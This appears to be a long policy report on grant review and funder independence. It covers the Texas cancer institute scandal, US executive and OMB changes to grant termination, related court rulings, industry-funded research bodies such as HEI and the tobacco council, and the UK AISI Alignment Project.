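In November, the institute disclosed a worse case. In 2010, it had awarded $11 million to Peloton Therapeutics, a Dallas start-up, without any scientific or commercial review. The company had appeared on the list of recommended projects that went to the oversight committee. Jerry Cobbs, the official in charge of commercial grants, resigned that month, and Bill Gimson, the executive director, resigned in December. Prosecutors later charged Cobbs with deceiving the committee, but a jury acquitted him in 2014.

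The state's leaders asked the institute to stop making new grants. In January 2013, the state auditor found fault with the approval of three awards worth $56 million in total: the Houston project, Peloton and a statewide network for clinical trials.

A law passed in 2013 overhauled the process. A group of senior staff and a state health official draws up a list of proposed awards from the reviewers' recommendations. A compliance officer must now certify that each one went through the required review before the oversight committee votes, and the committee needs a two-thirds majority to approve an award. The law removed two elected officials, the attorney general and the comptroller, from the committee. It also tightened the rules on conflicts of interest and barred grants to the institute's donors. The institute began making new awards again that autumn.

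The Texas reviewers had no power to stop the Houston award, so their strongest option was to leave. That worked because they were well known and the institute could not easily replace them, but it also left the state's cancer researchers without new grants for most of a year. The compliance officer's certificate is a much less disruptive safeguard. It makes it very hard to fund a project that reviewers have never seen, though it doesn't give them the final decision.

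Peloton's award turned out well. The company developed a cancer drug, belzutifan, and Merck bought the company in 2019 for more than $1 billion. But a single outcome cannot show whether skipping review was wise, and reviewers might well have approved the award anyway.

### Executive Order 14332

In Texas, officials paid for work that scientific reviewers had not approved. The more recent dispute in Washington is mainly about whether officials can refuse or stop work that reviewers have approved.

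President Trump signed Executive Order 14332, *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking*, on 7 August 2025. It applies to discretionary grants, in which an agency chooses the recipients. These include most federal research funding. Each agency head must designate senior political appointees to review calls for proposals and new awards. These appointees must check that an award fits the agency's priorities and the national interest and, where relevant, advances the president's policies.

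Peer review remains advisory, but the order bans appointees from routinely deferring to it, so an appointee who follows the panel every time risks breaking the rules. This reverses the usual presumption. At NIH, an institute director could always depart from a panel's ranking but had to justify doing so.

The order also required agencies to include a right to terminate "for convenience" in their grant terms. Federal rules already let an agency end a grant that no longer served its priorities, but only as the award's terms and the law allowed. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Grant Slam* (2025), by requiring new clauses, the administration in effect conceded that most existing agreements did not give it this power.

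#### The proposed rule

An executive order directs agencies but does not by itself change the regulations that bind grantees. On 29 May 2026, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and about 40 agencies proposed a rule to change those regulations. The rule would turn government-wide guidance into binding regulation, and OMB wanted it to take effect on 1 October, according to the National Law Review's *OMB Proposes Significant Revisions to the Uniform Guidance for Grants and Agreements*.

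Under the proposal, an agency could end a grant that did not serve its priorities or the national interest "as they exist at the time of termination". It would have to give written reasons, but no minimum notice period would apply, and one notice could cover a whole class of grants, according to Mondaq's *OMB Proposes Major Overhaul Of Uniform Guidance*. An agency could also suspend a grant for up to 90 days. Grantees could no longer appeal to the agency against a discretionary termination, so most would have to go to court to challenge one, according to Mondaq's *OMB Calls For More Agency Discretion To Terminate Awards, New Compliance Mandates*.

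The rule would also bar grantees from using federal money for publication costs unless a statute required it or the agency had approved the cost in advance, according to Mondaq's *OMB Proposes Major Overhaul Of Federal Grant-Making Rules*. If the agency refused, a team could still publish, but without other money it might have to choose a different journal.

OMB received at least 164,000 comments, many of them critical. In September, Congress used a temporary funding law to stop OMB from taking the rule further until 11 December. In November, more than 100 organisations complained that other agencies were adopting similar terms anyway, according to Inside Higher Ed's *Coalition Warns Congress That Trump Is Changing Grant Rules* (2026). They said the Department of Energy and NASA were among the agencies that had tried to put parts of the rule into their grant policies.

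#### What has changed at NSF and NIH

NSF has gone furthest in requiring approvals before an award. Its December 2025 memo added the sign-off by its Chief Science Officer. According to The EDU Ledger's *Education Department, NSF Move Forward With Changes to Federal Grant Rules* (2026), NSF proposed new grant terms on 24 August 2026. These would have made grants easier to cancel. Knott reported in *NSF Walks Back Changes to Grant Rules* (2026) that, after more than 3,200 comments, NSF dropped the provisions linked to OMB's rule and will reconsider them once OMB finishes that rule.

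NSF has also had no permanent director since April 2025, according to FedScoop's *Senate Democrats demand hearing for NSF director pick before committee vote*. An agency's head is best placed to resist pressure from above, and an acting head has less standing to do so.

Political involvement at NSF began before the order. FedScoop's *Records show White House, DOGE involvement in National Science Foundation grant terminations* quotes a May 2025 message in which an official working with the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team, wrote that the White House had just sent him a list of "misinformation related grants that should be terminated". The president's science adviser had told Congress that the White House was not involved in choosing which proposals NSF funds. A White House spokesperson said the adviser had been speaking only for his own office.

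In September 2026, the administration considered a much stronger control at NIH, an order to create a board that would decide which grants the agency could make. According to press accounts summarised in The Daily Beast's *Trump’s New Power Grab Revealed*, NIH's director and the head of OMB would both have sat on the board, and an award would have needed a unanimous vote, so either man could have blocked any grant. Susan Collins, the Republican who chairs the Senate's spending committee, objected in writing, and the White House dropped the plan the next day, according to a source in Roll Call's *White House drops executive order for tighter NIH purview* (2026).

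NIH has meanwhile become slower and more selective, though the order is only one possible cause. In 2025, NIH took about 44 days longer than usual to make awards, and new grants fell by 24%, according to *Trump Administration Continues to Delay “DEI” Research Grants, STEM Professors Talk Impacts* (2026), an article in the student newspaper The Wesleyan Argus. Since 2025, NIH has also committed the full multi-year funding for many grants at the start, which leaves less money for new ones.

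According to Truthout's opinion article *Don't Be Fooled*, researchers allege in a lawsuit filed on 16 September that NIH searches applications and existing grants for 235 terms, such as "gender", and systematically rejects applications that contain them. The researchers still have to prove these claims.

### What the courts have decided

The most important ruling so far concerns cancellations that began before the August 2025 order. In the first half of 2025, agencies terminated hundreds of grants to University of California researchers under earlier orders against diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes. The agencies found many of these grants through keyword searches. One cancelled NSF project was titled "Effects of Leaf Diversity on Aquatic Insect Colonizer Diversity", according to CalMatters' *U.S. Supreme Court rejects Trump’s effort to impose DEI policies on UC* (2026).

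Six researchers sued in June 2025. District judge Rita Lin found that the agencies had probably ended the grants because of the views they thought the research expressed, and ordered them to restore the funding. The Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld her order in May 2026. It wrote that the government had ended individual grants within existing programmes because of their perceived viewpoints, which went beyond exercising "its power to choose the programs it funds". On 16 November, the Supreme Court declined to hear the government's appeal, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants*.

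The appeals court thus drew much the same line as the Haldane principle, between choosing a programme and singling out projects within it. But it based its ruling on the First Amendment to the US constitution, which protects speech, so the ruling helps researchers who can show that officials punished a viewpoint. It would probably not help a team whose grant ended because the agency had moved on to another subject or run short of money.

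The ruling is also preliminary, because both courts decided only that the researchers were likely to win. The Supreme Court gave no reasons, so its refusal sets no precedent. A lawyer for the researchers told CalMatters that the decision did not bind courts elsewhere, but that they would probably find it persuasive.

Researchers without a free-speech claim have a harder time challenging a cancelled grant. EdSource's *Supreme Court Declines Trump’s Effort to Gut UC Research Grants* notes that in 2025 the Supreme Court indicated that claims over cancelled grants belong in the Court of Federal Claims. That court mainly awards money and cannot normally order an agency to restart a grant. A team could win two years later, after its members had taken other jobs.

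### Who should answer for public money?

The administration's case begins with accountability. OMB argues that some awards have departed from the purposes Congress authorised, failed to serve the public, wasted money and damaged trust in government. Mondaq's *Proposed 2 C.F.R. Part 200 Changes* quotes OMB's complaint about grants that "promote a woke policy agenda". John Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, argued for accountability without the ideological complaint. He objected to passing spending bills and then letting agency staff do as they like with the money, and told Roll Call for *Lame-duck effort brewing to protect NIH grantmaking* (2026) that the staff "ought to have supervision".

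The government made a related argument to the Supreme Court, as reported in Higher Ed Dive's *Supreme Court declines Trump bid to revive DEI research funding cuts*. It argued that if judges can force an agency to keep paying for research that contradicts its policy, every future administration will find it harder to support the work it was elected to support. A later government that wanted to end grants promoting something it considered false would face the same obstacle.

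Some of this is persuasive. Reviewers are not elected, they belong to the community that receives the money, and their tastes may differ from the public's. The evidence on reviewers' reliability also weakens the claim that every departure from a panel's ranking harms science. If reviewers can hardly rank the best third of applications, an official who chooses among them on other grounds may lose little quality. The applications that NIH staff funded as exceptions to the ranking did better than their scores had predicted.

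But that defence of discretion applies only to choosing between proposals of similar merit. It does not justify funding a weak proposal or cancelling a good project halfway through. And the officials in those NIH cases were scientific staff who knew the field, whereas the order requires approval from political appointees, who may have no experience with research proposals.

Scientific societies object that the new system would replace merit with politics. According to Education Week's *The Future of Education Research* (2026), the American Educational Research Association warned that decisions driven by ideology could affect whether projects are finished and how people may use the findings. In November, the American Institute of Biological Sciences and 70 other organisations asked congressional leaders to block OMB's rule and protect NIH from political interference (AIBS, 2026). These groups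 represent people who depend on grants, so they have an interest in the outcome, as does a government that wants to reward its supporters.

The larger coalition that wrote to Congress added a constitutional objection. Congress decides how much to spend and on what, and it had just told OMB to wait. The coalition argued that an agency that copies the delayed rule into its own terms reduces Congress's control over federal money "regardless of which party controls the executive branch". On this view, the new powers give the president more control over grants at the expense of Congress, which voters also elected.

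Both sides accept that elected officials may set priorities. They disagree about whether officials may also decide on individual projects, and whether they may apply new priorities to grants already made. The argument from accountability is weaker on both questions. Voters can see a minister cut a programme and argue about it, but few will learn that an appointee struck one project from a list of 400, and the appointee's reasons may never become public. A government that wants accountability at that level could publish each departure from a panel's advice, with the official's name and reason.

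### What happens to a promise of second-stage money

A government funder can already decline to continue a staged grant at the gate, as NIH can with its phased awards. A power to terminate at will matters most after the gate, once the deception team has passed its test and the funder has promised the remaining £450,000.

Termination for convenience comes from government purchasing. An army that has ordered 10,000 tents and no longer needs them can cancel those not yet made. It normally pays the supplier for the finished tents, a reasonable profit on them and the cost of winding up, and the supplier can sell its spare canvas. A half-finished study has no such resale value. If the deception team has built its monitor but not tested it, the funder has spent most of the money and learned almost nothing.

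In the last section's worked example, the 80/20 gate brought an expected gain of £216,000 per project. Suppose officials cancel one in ten of the continued projects halfway through the £800,000 second stage, for reasons unrelated to their results. For every 100 projects started, the funder saves about £1.5 million but loses successes worth £7.2 million, so its expected gain falls to about £159,000 per project. If officials cancelled 38% of the continued projects, the expected gain would fall to zero.

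That calculation assumes that researchers behave as before, which is unlikely. If the funder cancels a tenth of its grants each year, an ambitious project with a 38% chance of passing the gate has a 31% chance of passing and then reaching the end of a two-year second stage. Good researchers with other offers may not apply, and those who do have more reason to choose work that produces something publishable every few months. The funder also can't credibly commit to continuing a grant, as Manso's model requires, while it keeps the right to stop for any reason.

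A milestone also motivates a team less if a change of priorities can end the grant anyway. The team works towards 160 detections because reaching that number should secure its future, but without that assurance it makes sense to spend some of the effort on avoiding trouble with officials. A biologist at Wesleyan University who studies how temperature determines sex in reptiles has already had to change the wording of his proposals, according to The Wesleyan Argus. A team submitting a revised design at a gate would have the same worry, since officials could search that document too. The deception team might avoid the word "misinformation" even where it was the right one.

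Suspension is a smaller threat but could do similar damage. The deception team would spend about £18,750 a month in its second stage. A 90-day suspension under OMB's proposed rule would force the team to find about £56,000 or lose its staff, even if the funder then continued the grant.

If an agency commits all of a grant's money at the outset, the later years don't depend on future budgets. But a US grantee generally draws the money as it spends it, so an agency that ends the grant early can keep the rest. When the University of California case reached the Supreme Court, the government said about $59 million remained unspent on the disputed grants.

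A government that wants researchers to trust its promise of second-stage funding has to give up some of its freedom to cancel. It could limit termination after the gate to causes named in the grant, such as fraud, a broken condition or the loss of the programme's budget. It could also promise three months' notice, agree to pay the cost of closing the project properly, and let an independent body hear appeals. Education Week reports a similar limit in US education research before 2025, when the government could cancel an active project for failing on finances, performance or reporting, but not solely because its priorities had changed.

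## How can a panel stay independent of companies and donors?

A company often has more at stake in a research result than a government does. If a study finds that exhaust fumes shorten lives, carmakers may have to redesign their engines. But companies also have money and data that researchers need, and researchers would learn less if they refused both. Donors seldom have a product to protect, but they may have a favourite theory, so the same safeguards apply to them.

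Three American bodies have taken industry money and let outside scientists decide how to spend at least some of it. The Health Effects Institute (HEI) studies air pollution with money from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the motor industry. The Gulf of Mexico Research Initiative spent $500 million from BP after the company's 2010 oil spill. The Council for Tobacco Research belonged to the cigarette makers, who closed it in the late 1990s. The table compares them at the five points where a funder can influence research.

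| Point of influence | Health Effects Institute | Gulf of Mexico Research Initiative | Council for Tobacco Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the topic | Sponsors advise on a five-year plan | An agreement with BP fixed five themes, and the board wrote the calls | The companies set the council's purpose |
| Choosing the reviewers | A board that both sides accept appoints the committees | BP chose half the board, and five states chose the other half | The companies' own organisation chose the advisory board |
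| Making the award | Research committee and board | Board | Advisory board for ordinary grants, lawyers for many others |
| Deciding on continuation | Research committee | Board | Advisory board, council staff or lawyers |
| Controlling publication | The institute publishes all results with a critique | Researchers publish without BP's approval | Ordinary grantees could publish, but the council had more control over contract research |

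### The Health Effects Institute

*Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence* (Greenbaum, 2022) traces the Health Effects Institute (HEI), which Greenbaum then led, to a dispute in the late 1970s. A 1977 law required vehicle companies to test the health effects of their emissions. EPA and the industry distrusted each other, and each produced science to defend its own position. The head of EPA and the companies' chief executives agreed to jointly fund research that both sides could trust, and HEI opened in 1980.

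EPA's head and the main industry sponsors must agree on the members of the Health Effects Institute's (HEI's) board. The board then appoints the scientific committees without asking the sponsors. A sponsor can therefore keep a hostile person off the board, but it can't pick who judges a study. The board's founding chair was Archibald Cox, who served until 2001 according to HEI's *Annual Report 2025* (2025). Cox was the prosecutor whom President Nixon had ordered his officials to fire during the Watergate scandal, so he would have been hard to portray as a servant of either EPA or industry.

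*HEI's Research and Review Processes* describes how the Health Effects Institute funds a study. The research committee consults the sponsors and others about priorities, then publishes a call for applications. A temporary panel judges the scientific quality of the applications, and the committee decides which would work well together as a programme. The board makes a final check of the recommended studies and how the committee chose them. While a study runs, the committee monitors it through reports, workshops and site visits.

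The research committee's involvement ends when the team submits its final report. A separate review committee then assesses the study and writes a commentary on its strengths and weaknesses. The reviewers had no part in choosing or overseeing the study, so they have no earlier choice of their own to defend.

Researchers may publish in journals, but they must also give HEI a full report of every analysis they performed. HEI publishes that report with the commentary, whether the findings are positive or negative. This prevents teams from reporting only the analyses that worked and sponsors from suppressing results they dislike. HEI takes no policy positions because, Greenbaum explains, its board worried that people would read later results as a defence of its earlier positions.

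The Health Effects Institute (HEI) does not keep its sponsors completely separate from its work. It lets their employees sit on committees that advise it on science and technology, as long as those committees have no role in selecting, overseeing or reviewing studies. In its annual report, HEI also thanks the outside peer reviewers in its energy programme, who include employees of ExxonMobil, the American Petroleum Institute and EPA, all of which fund HEI. These employees may not have reviewed funded studies, because the programme also publishes literature reviews and guides, and the report does not list which documents each person reviewed. HEI would still do well to publish that list, because it promises to keep sponsors out of evaluation.

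This much checking also takes time. In 1986, six years after HEI opened, it had completed four projects and had 49 under way, according to *Air Quality Standards*, a review of the institute by the US government's audit office (GAO).

#### The Six Cities reanalysis

In 1993, Douglas Dockery and colleagues at Harvard published a study that had followed 8,111 adults in six US cities for 14 to 16 years. After adjusting for smoking and other differences, they found a death rate 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the cleanest. A larger study, using American Cancer Society data on about half a million people, found a difference of 17%. EPA relied on both when it set its first limits on fine particles in 1997.

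The limits would cost industry a lot of money, and companies and members of Congress demanded the Harvard data. The researchers refused to release it because they had promised the participants confidentiality. EPA, industry and Congress then called for an independent reanalysis, and Harvard agreed to open its records to a team that HEI would choose.

HEI selected a group led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. The group checked samples of the data against original questionnaires and death certificates and repeated the calculations, which gave 28% and 18%. It then tried other statistical models and added possible explanations that the original teams had left out. The link between fine particles and deaths remained in most of these tests. But it was stronger among people with less education, and in the Cancer Society data it weakened when the group accounted for sulphur dioxide,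 another pollutant.

In 2000, HEI published a report that carmakers had helped pay for and that supported regulation much of industry was fighting. This is good evidence that HEI was independent of the companies, but weaker evidence that it was independent of EPA, which had reason to be pleased. A later HEI experiment is a better test of its independence from EPA. Researchers exposed 87 healthy older adults to ozone at levels near and above the legal limit and found no clear effect on the heart or blood vessels, which gave EPA no new argument for a tighter limit.

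The political dispute continued after the Six Cities report, and in 2013 a committee of the House of Representatives subpoenaed EPA for the underlying data. Independent review can settle whether a calculation is right, but opponents of a regulation may have other reasons to keep arguing.

#### HEI's funding in 2025 and 2026

The independence of the Health Effects Institute (HEI) depends partly on a balance between its two main sources of money, EPA and industry. HEI reports that EPA's grants for its core air pollution programme fell from $4.3 million to $2.2 million in the year to June 2025, while industry contributions stayed at about $5.3 million. Industry contributed $2.36 for each dollar of those EPA grants, up from $1.22 the year before. HEI gives no reason for the fall in its accounts.

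EPA's total payments to the Health Effects Institute (HEI) rose slightly because its contracts for HEI's energy research more than doubled, to $5.1 million. But HEI funds its programmes separately, so money for studying oil and gas sites does not pay for research on exhaust fumes.

HEI also spent $2.5 million more than it received, and its net assets fell to $5.9 million. The whole fall was in money that donors had given for particular purposes, which HEI was always going to spend, so it is less serious than it looks. Unrestricted funds rose slightly, to $2.1 million. The outlook for EPA's share is worse. According to ECOS's *FY 2027 President's Budget Request* (2026), a summary by an association of state environmental agencies, the president's request for 2027 would cut EPA's science and technology account by 32%, from $744 million to $508 million. Congress may refuse, and the cut would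 not necessarily fall on HEI. EPA's past commitments were larger, and it lists a single $25 million award to the institute under a 2010 call.

HEI would find it harder to persuade an environmental group that it answers to both sides if industry came to pay most of its core budget, even if its committees and rules stayed the same.

### The Gulf of Mexico Research Initiative

After the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in April 2010, BP's well leaked oil into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days. In May, BP promised $500 million over ten years for independent research on the spill. Meanwhile, its lawyers were trying to hire some of the scientists who could have done that research to work on the company's legal defence. The *Press-Register*, a newspaper in Mobile, Alabama, reported that July that the lawyers' contracts offered about $250 an hour and barred scientists from publishing or sharing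 their data for at least three years.

BP gave out some first-year grants quickly, mostly to universities in the region. The rest were delayed while the White House pressed the company to involve the governors of the Gulf states. In March 2011, BP signed an agreement with the Gulf of Mexico Alliance, a partnership of the five states. The agreement committed BP to pay the full sum and gave control of the research to a board of 20 scientists and research managers. BP appointed ten of them, and the states appointed the other ten through the alliance. Rita Colwell, a former director of NSF, chaired the board. John Shepherd, the ocean scientist who had called the SPICE balloon "an optional extra", was a member.

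The agreement named five themes: where the oil went, how it broke down, what it did to living things, how to improve the response to spills, and how spills affect public health. The board wrote calls for proposals within these themes, sent the proposals to outside reviewers and made the awards. In the first large round, in 2011, eight groups of institutions won about $110 million for three years. To get more funding after that, they had to compete again with newcomers. Researchers had to make their data public and could publish without BP's permission.

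BP was fighting the government in court over its penalties during much of this period, so it had a stake in findings about the damage. The initiative still funded research with results unwelcome to BP. For example, Jeffrey Chanton of Florida State University and colleagues used its money to estimate that several million gallons of oil had settled on the sea floor.

The agreement protected only the research it covered. In 2012, BP used a court order to obtain more than 3,000 private emails from two scientists at the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution who had helped the government estimate the size of the leak. The board was free to choose any project within the five themes, but it could not study why the well had blown out because the themes excluded that question.

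Most published assessments of the initiative come from people who ran it. Colwell and colleagues (2014) called it *A New Research Paradigm*, and Shepherd and colleagues described its workings in the journal *Oceanography* in 2016. By the time it ended in 2020, its grantees had published more than 1,000 papers and deposited thousands of data sets. This output shows that the board spent the money productively, but not that it chose better projects than NSF would have with the same $500 million, because nobody ran that comparison.

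### The Council for Tobacco Research

In December 1953, after experiments showed that cigarette tar caused tumours in mice, the heads of the largest US cigarette companies met in New York. The next month, they announced in more than 400 newspapers that they would pay for research on smoking and health. They promised an advisory board of scientists "disinterested in the cigarette industry". The organisation they founded was renamed the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964.

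The council set up a scientific advisory board of established researchers, who reviewed applications and awarded grants to universities. Many grants paid for respectable work on the basic biology of cancer and heart disease. *What Scientists Funded by the Tobacco Industry Believe about the Hazards of Cigarette Smoking* (Cummings, Sciandra and colleagues, 1991) surveyed the council's grantees. More than 90% agreed that smoking causes most lung cancer deaths, a claim the companies were still publicly disputing.

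The grantees' honesty helped the industry. Companies could point to the well-known universities they funded and tell the public that the question needed more research. A study of how cells divide would not embarrass a cigarette maker, however well the scientists did it.

From the mid-1960s, the council also paid for what it called special projects, which did not go through the advisory board. In *Lawyer Control of the Tobacco Industry's External Research Program*, Bero, Barnes and colleagues (1995) used a tobacco company's internal documents to reconstruct how the system worked. Industry lawyers picked many of the projects, with little regard for scientific merit. They wanted results and expert witnesses they could use in court and before Congress. One recipient was Carl Seltzer, a Harvard researcher who disputed that smoking caused heart disease.

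According to notes of a 1981 meeting of company lawyers, the original idea was that the council's scientific director would look at each proposed special project. If he liked it, the council paid for it. If he did not, it became a "lawyers' special project", and the companies paid for it through their lawyers. His refusal changed who paid but did not stop the research. Using lawyers also gave the companies a reason to claim in court that the documents were confidential.

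The council could also pressure researchers after funding them. Freddy Homburger, who exposed hamsters to cigarette smoke under a contract with the council in the early 1970s, later testified that its representatives pressed him not to describe the growths he found as cancer.

The companies agreed to close the council as part of their 1998 settlement with 46 US states. In 2006, federal judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the companies had deceived the public for decades and had used the council to do it. An appeals court upheld most of her decision in 2009.

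The advisory board may have judged every application it received fairly, but a company can also fund research without its panel's approval. Suppose a panel controls £8 million of a company's £10 million research budget, and the company's lawyers control the rest. If the panel turns down a bad study, the lawyers can fund it the next day, and an outsider who sees the company's name on the paper may assume that the panel approved it. A panel in that position should insist on a public list of every project the funder supports on the subject, showing who approved each one. If the funder refuses, the members can at least stop letting it use their names.

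### Does sponsorship change results?

The tobacco industry's behaviour was extreme, and the best evidence on how company money usually affects research comes from medicine. The Cochrane review *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers that had compared drug and device studies by source of funding. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as others to report favourable results on whether the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion. If half of independent studies were favourable on each measure, about 64% of company-sponsored studies would have favourable results and 67% would have favourable conclusions.

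The conclusions of company-sponsored studies also matched their results less often. But these studies did no worse on the usual quality checks, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments, and did somewhat better on blinding, which means hiding from patients or doctors who received which treatment. A reviewer who read only the methods section would probably not have noticed a problem.

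A company can get favourable results honestly by choosing a question whose answer it expects to favour its product. Flacco, Manzoli and colleagues (2015) looked at trials that compared treatments directly with each other. Of the 57 industry-funded trials designed to show that a treatment was about as good as its rival, 55 had the result the sponsor wanted. The companies could have got these results without altering any data, because a firm that knows its drug well can pick the rival treatment, dose and outcome that suit it.

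Selective publication can have an equally large effect. Suppose researchers run 40 sound studies and 20 favour the product. If the sponsor publishes all 20 of these but only 10 of the other 20, 67% of the published studies will be favourable, compared with 50% of all the studies. The published share is 1.33 times the true share, which is close to the ratio the Cochrane review found.

Companies that sponsor trials often have the power to suppress results. Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues (2016) examined the plans of 647 clinical trials with industry involvement. An agreement on publication was mentioned in 456 of them, and 86% of those agreements let the company at least review a paper before publication, with some letting it block the paper. Because the 86% includes agreements that only allowed review, it overstates how often a company could have suppressed a result.

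The gap can be far larger when authors interpret other people's findings. Barnes and Bero (1998) collected 106 review articles on whether secondhand smoke is harmful. Among articles whose authors had links to the tobacco industry, 94% concluded that it was not harmful, compared with 13% of the rest. Most of these authors had access to the same published evidence.

None of these studies assigned funding at random. Companies may choose to test products that are more likely to work, which would produce more favourable results without any bias, and non-profit funders have preferences of their own. The Cochrane figures also cover only drugs and devices. More importantly for a funder, they are evidence of a problem but don't show how well an independent panel solves it, because they compare company money with other money rather than company money with and without a panel.

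### Which safeguards did the work?

A long funding commitment protects a panel from threats to withdraw its money. Once BP had signed for ten years, it could not respond to a damaging paper by withholding the next year's funding. HEI's sponsors renew its plan and funding every five years, so a sponsor that lost patience would have to wait for the current plan to end or break with it openly. The cigarette companies, by contrast, could have closed their council at any time. The protection weakens towards the end of a commitment, when the panel may hope for a renewal.

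Pooling money helps keep a panel independent only if the funders want different things. HEI takes money from 19 makers of vehicles and engines, so no single company could easily shut it down. But the cigarette makers also pooled their money, and because they all wanted the same answer, pooling only gave them a larger budget. HEI is protected mainly because EPA funds it alongside the companies. A finding that suits one side will often displease the other, and each has reason to watch for favours to the other.

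Funders can also have some say over a board without controlling its decisions. HEI's sponsors have to accept the same members, which favours people neither side distrusts. BP and the Gulf states each chose half of their board. Either could have filled its half with allies, but they mostly appointed scientists with reputations to protect, and no faction could win without persuading someone from the other half. No outside party chose any members of the tobacco advisory board.

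Guaranteed publication was probably the most important of the four safeguards in the Six Cities case. By the time a sponsor knows the result, the money is spent and the reviewers have finished, so its last chance to avoid embarrassment is to stop the paper, which HEI's rule prevents. The rule also makes the other safeguards easier to check, because outsiders can see whether a body ever publishes anything its funders dislike. But it doesn't affect which questions get studied, and all three bodies left funders some influence over that choice.

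These three cases don't show how much each safeguard matters, because HEI and the Gulf initiative had several at once and the tobacco council lacked nearly all of them. The council did have a distinguished advisory board, so a funder that adopted only that safeguard would be repeating the tobacco industry's arrangement.

### Will companies still pay and share their data?

Companies can have good reasons to pay for research that they cannot control and that may damage their business. They get some influence over the research questions. Sponsors of the Health Effects Institute (HEI) help to shape its five-year plan, and HEI's *Strategic Research Plan* (2025) notes that they value its willingness to adjust budgets when new needs arise. Companies may also gain evidence that a regulator will believe, whereas EPA might dismiss a carmaker's own study showing that a fuel is safe.

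A funder can still lose interest after promising long-term support, and formal independence may not persuade critics. In 2017, the tobacco company Philip Morris International promised about $80 million a year for 12 years to a new Foundation for a Smoke-Free World. The foundation was formally independent, but the World Health Organization refused to work with it, and many researchers stayed away. The company later reduced the yearly payments, and in 2023 it made a final grant and ended its support.

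Data is harder to secure than money, because a company can comply slowly or claim that the relevant files are commercial secrets. But a panel's independence can make data easier to get. Harvard refused to give its records to companies that wanted to discredit its study, but gave them to a team HEI had chosen. In 2011, after critics accused researchers paid by the device maker Medtronic of understating the risks of Infuse, a product that helps bone to grow in spinal surgery, the company gave Yale University its full trial data and $2.5 million. Yale chose two outside teams, at the University of York and Oregon Health & Science University, to analyse the data separately. In 2013, both reported that the product had little or no advantage over a bone graft.

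Medtronic was under heavy public pressure, including a Senate inquiry, and a company without a scandal may be less generous, so the panel should ask for its terms before the company signs. If an AI company offered to pay for the deception study, the contract could require it to provide the model and its records by a fixed date, let the panel decide what counts as a genuine secret, and keep paying the team for every month the data is late.

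## How are AI safety research grants reviewed and staged today?

A team planning a study like the deception one could have applied in 2025 to a government fund with a review panel, a fund backed by AI companies, or a foundation whose own staff decide. Most of the money now comes from the foundation. The government fund is much smaller, but it is the closest to the arrangements described so far and has published more about how it works.

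### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In July 2025 it opened the Alignment Project, a pooled fund for research on getting AI systems to act as people intend. The fund began with £15 million and grew to £27 million when OpenAI, Microsoft and others joined. Its grants usually range from £50,000 to £1 million, so it could have paid for the £600,000 study. But it recommends that projects last six to 24 months, so the deception team would have had to fit three years of work into two.

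UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* required applicants to first submit an expression of interest, with up to 500 words on the research problem, 500 on the expected results and timetable, and 200 on the budget. AISI researchers, known as research sponsors, judged these forms on relevance, feasibility, novelty, practical use and the team's ability to deliver, and an application had to pass on all five.

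UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. About 700 applications failed at the first stage, some perhaps on eligibility, and only 41 failed after the panel had seen a full proposal. The published timetable gave the institute one week for the first stage, from 10 to 17 September. If every applicant used the full word limits, the sponsors had nearly a million words to read in that week.

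Keeping only one in eight applications removes far more than the weak ones, and NIH's reviewers could not reliably rank applications once the weak ones were removed. Luck probably decided many of those 700 cases, unless the institute's researchers are much better judges than NIH's reviewers or most of the applications were poor.

#### Help with the revised design

The 101 shortlisted teams had about four weeks to write a full application, each with a research sponsor to advise on scope, methods, risks and budget. UK AISI told applicants in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* that sponsors would not sit on the final panel, "to avoid advocacy bias". Sponsors were also not allowed to tell applicants the outcome.

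A sponsor who noticed that the deception team was writing its own test could have persuaded the team to bring in outside writers before the panel saw the plan. The panel would then have had no reason to set a condition, and nobody would have had to check a revised design later. A team that thinks a sponsor's advice is wrong can also ignore it with less risk than ignoring the panel's, because the sponsor doesn't vote on the final decision. But only teams that passed the first screening got this help. The rest received no individual feedback, though they could revise their proposals for a later round.

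#### Who judged the full applications

An assessment panel reviewed the full applications and made recommendations, and a selection board made the decisions. UK AISI promised that the panel would be independent of the research sponsors, but this would still allow a sponsor's colleagues at the institute to sit on it. When the institute announced the awards, it credited "expert reviewers and a moderation board" but did not name them or their employers.

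The guidance also allowed each funder in the coalition to "review and score applications according to their own criteria", but did not specify how much weight these scores would carry. A company could use its scores to steer its money away from work it disliked, although the institute's announcement gives no sign that any funder did so. The Health Effects Institute, by contrast, keeps its sponsors out of selection.

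OpenAI gave $7.5 million, or about £5.6 million, roughly a fifth of the fund. It stated in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money did not create a new selection process "nor influence the existing process", and that it would pay for more projects that reviewers had already vetted. This is easier to believe because the money arrived after the reviews and so could not change them, though it could still affect which of the remaining projects receive a grant. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services joined when the fund opened, so the timing does not offer the same reassurance about them.

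#### An adviser whose organisation received a grant

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, is one of the Alignment Project's expert advisers. He also founded LawZero, a non-profit among the project's 60 grantees. LawZero is developing what it calls Scientist AI, in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Both communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning.

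UK AISI says the advisers guide the project's direction and research focus. According to its *How to apply*, they may also support grantees' research. Neither role involves choosing grants, and nothing in these documents suggests that Bengio helped judge LawZero's application.

UK AISI told applicants that it would consider conflicts of interest from the first review onwards. Its guidance does not specify which ties count, how far back they go or who must withdraw from which decision. NIH and NSF publish all of these rules, including how many months back co-authorship with an applicant counts as a conflict. UK AISI may well have a detailed internal recusal rule, but readers cannot tell from its guidance how it handled an application from an adviser's organisation.

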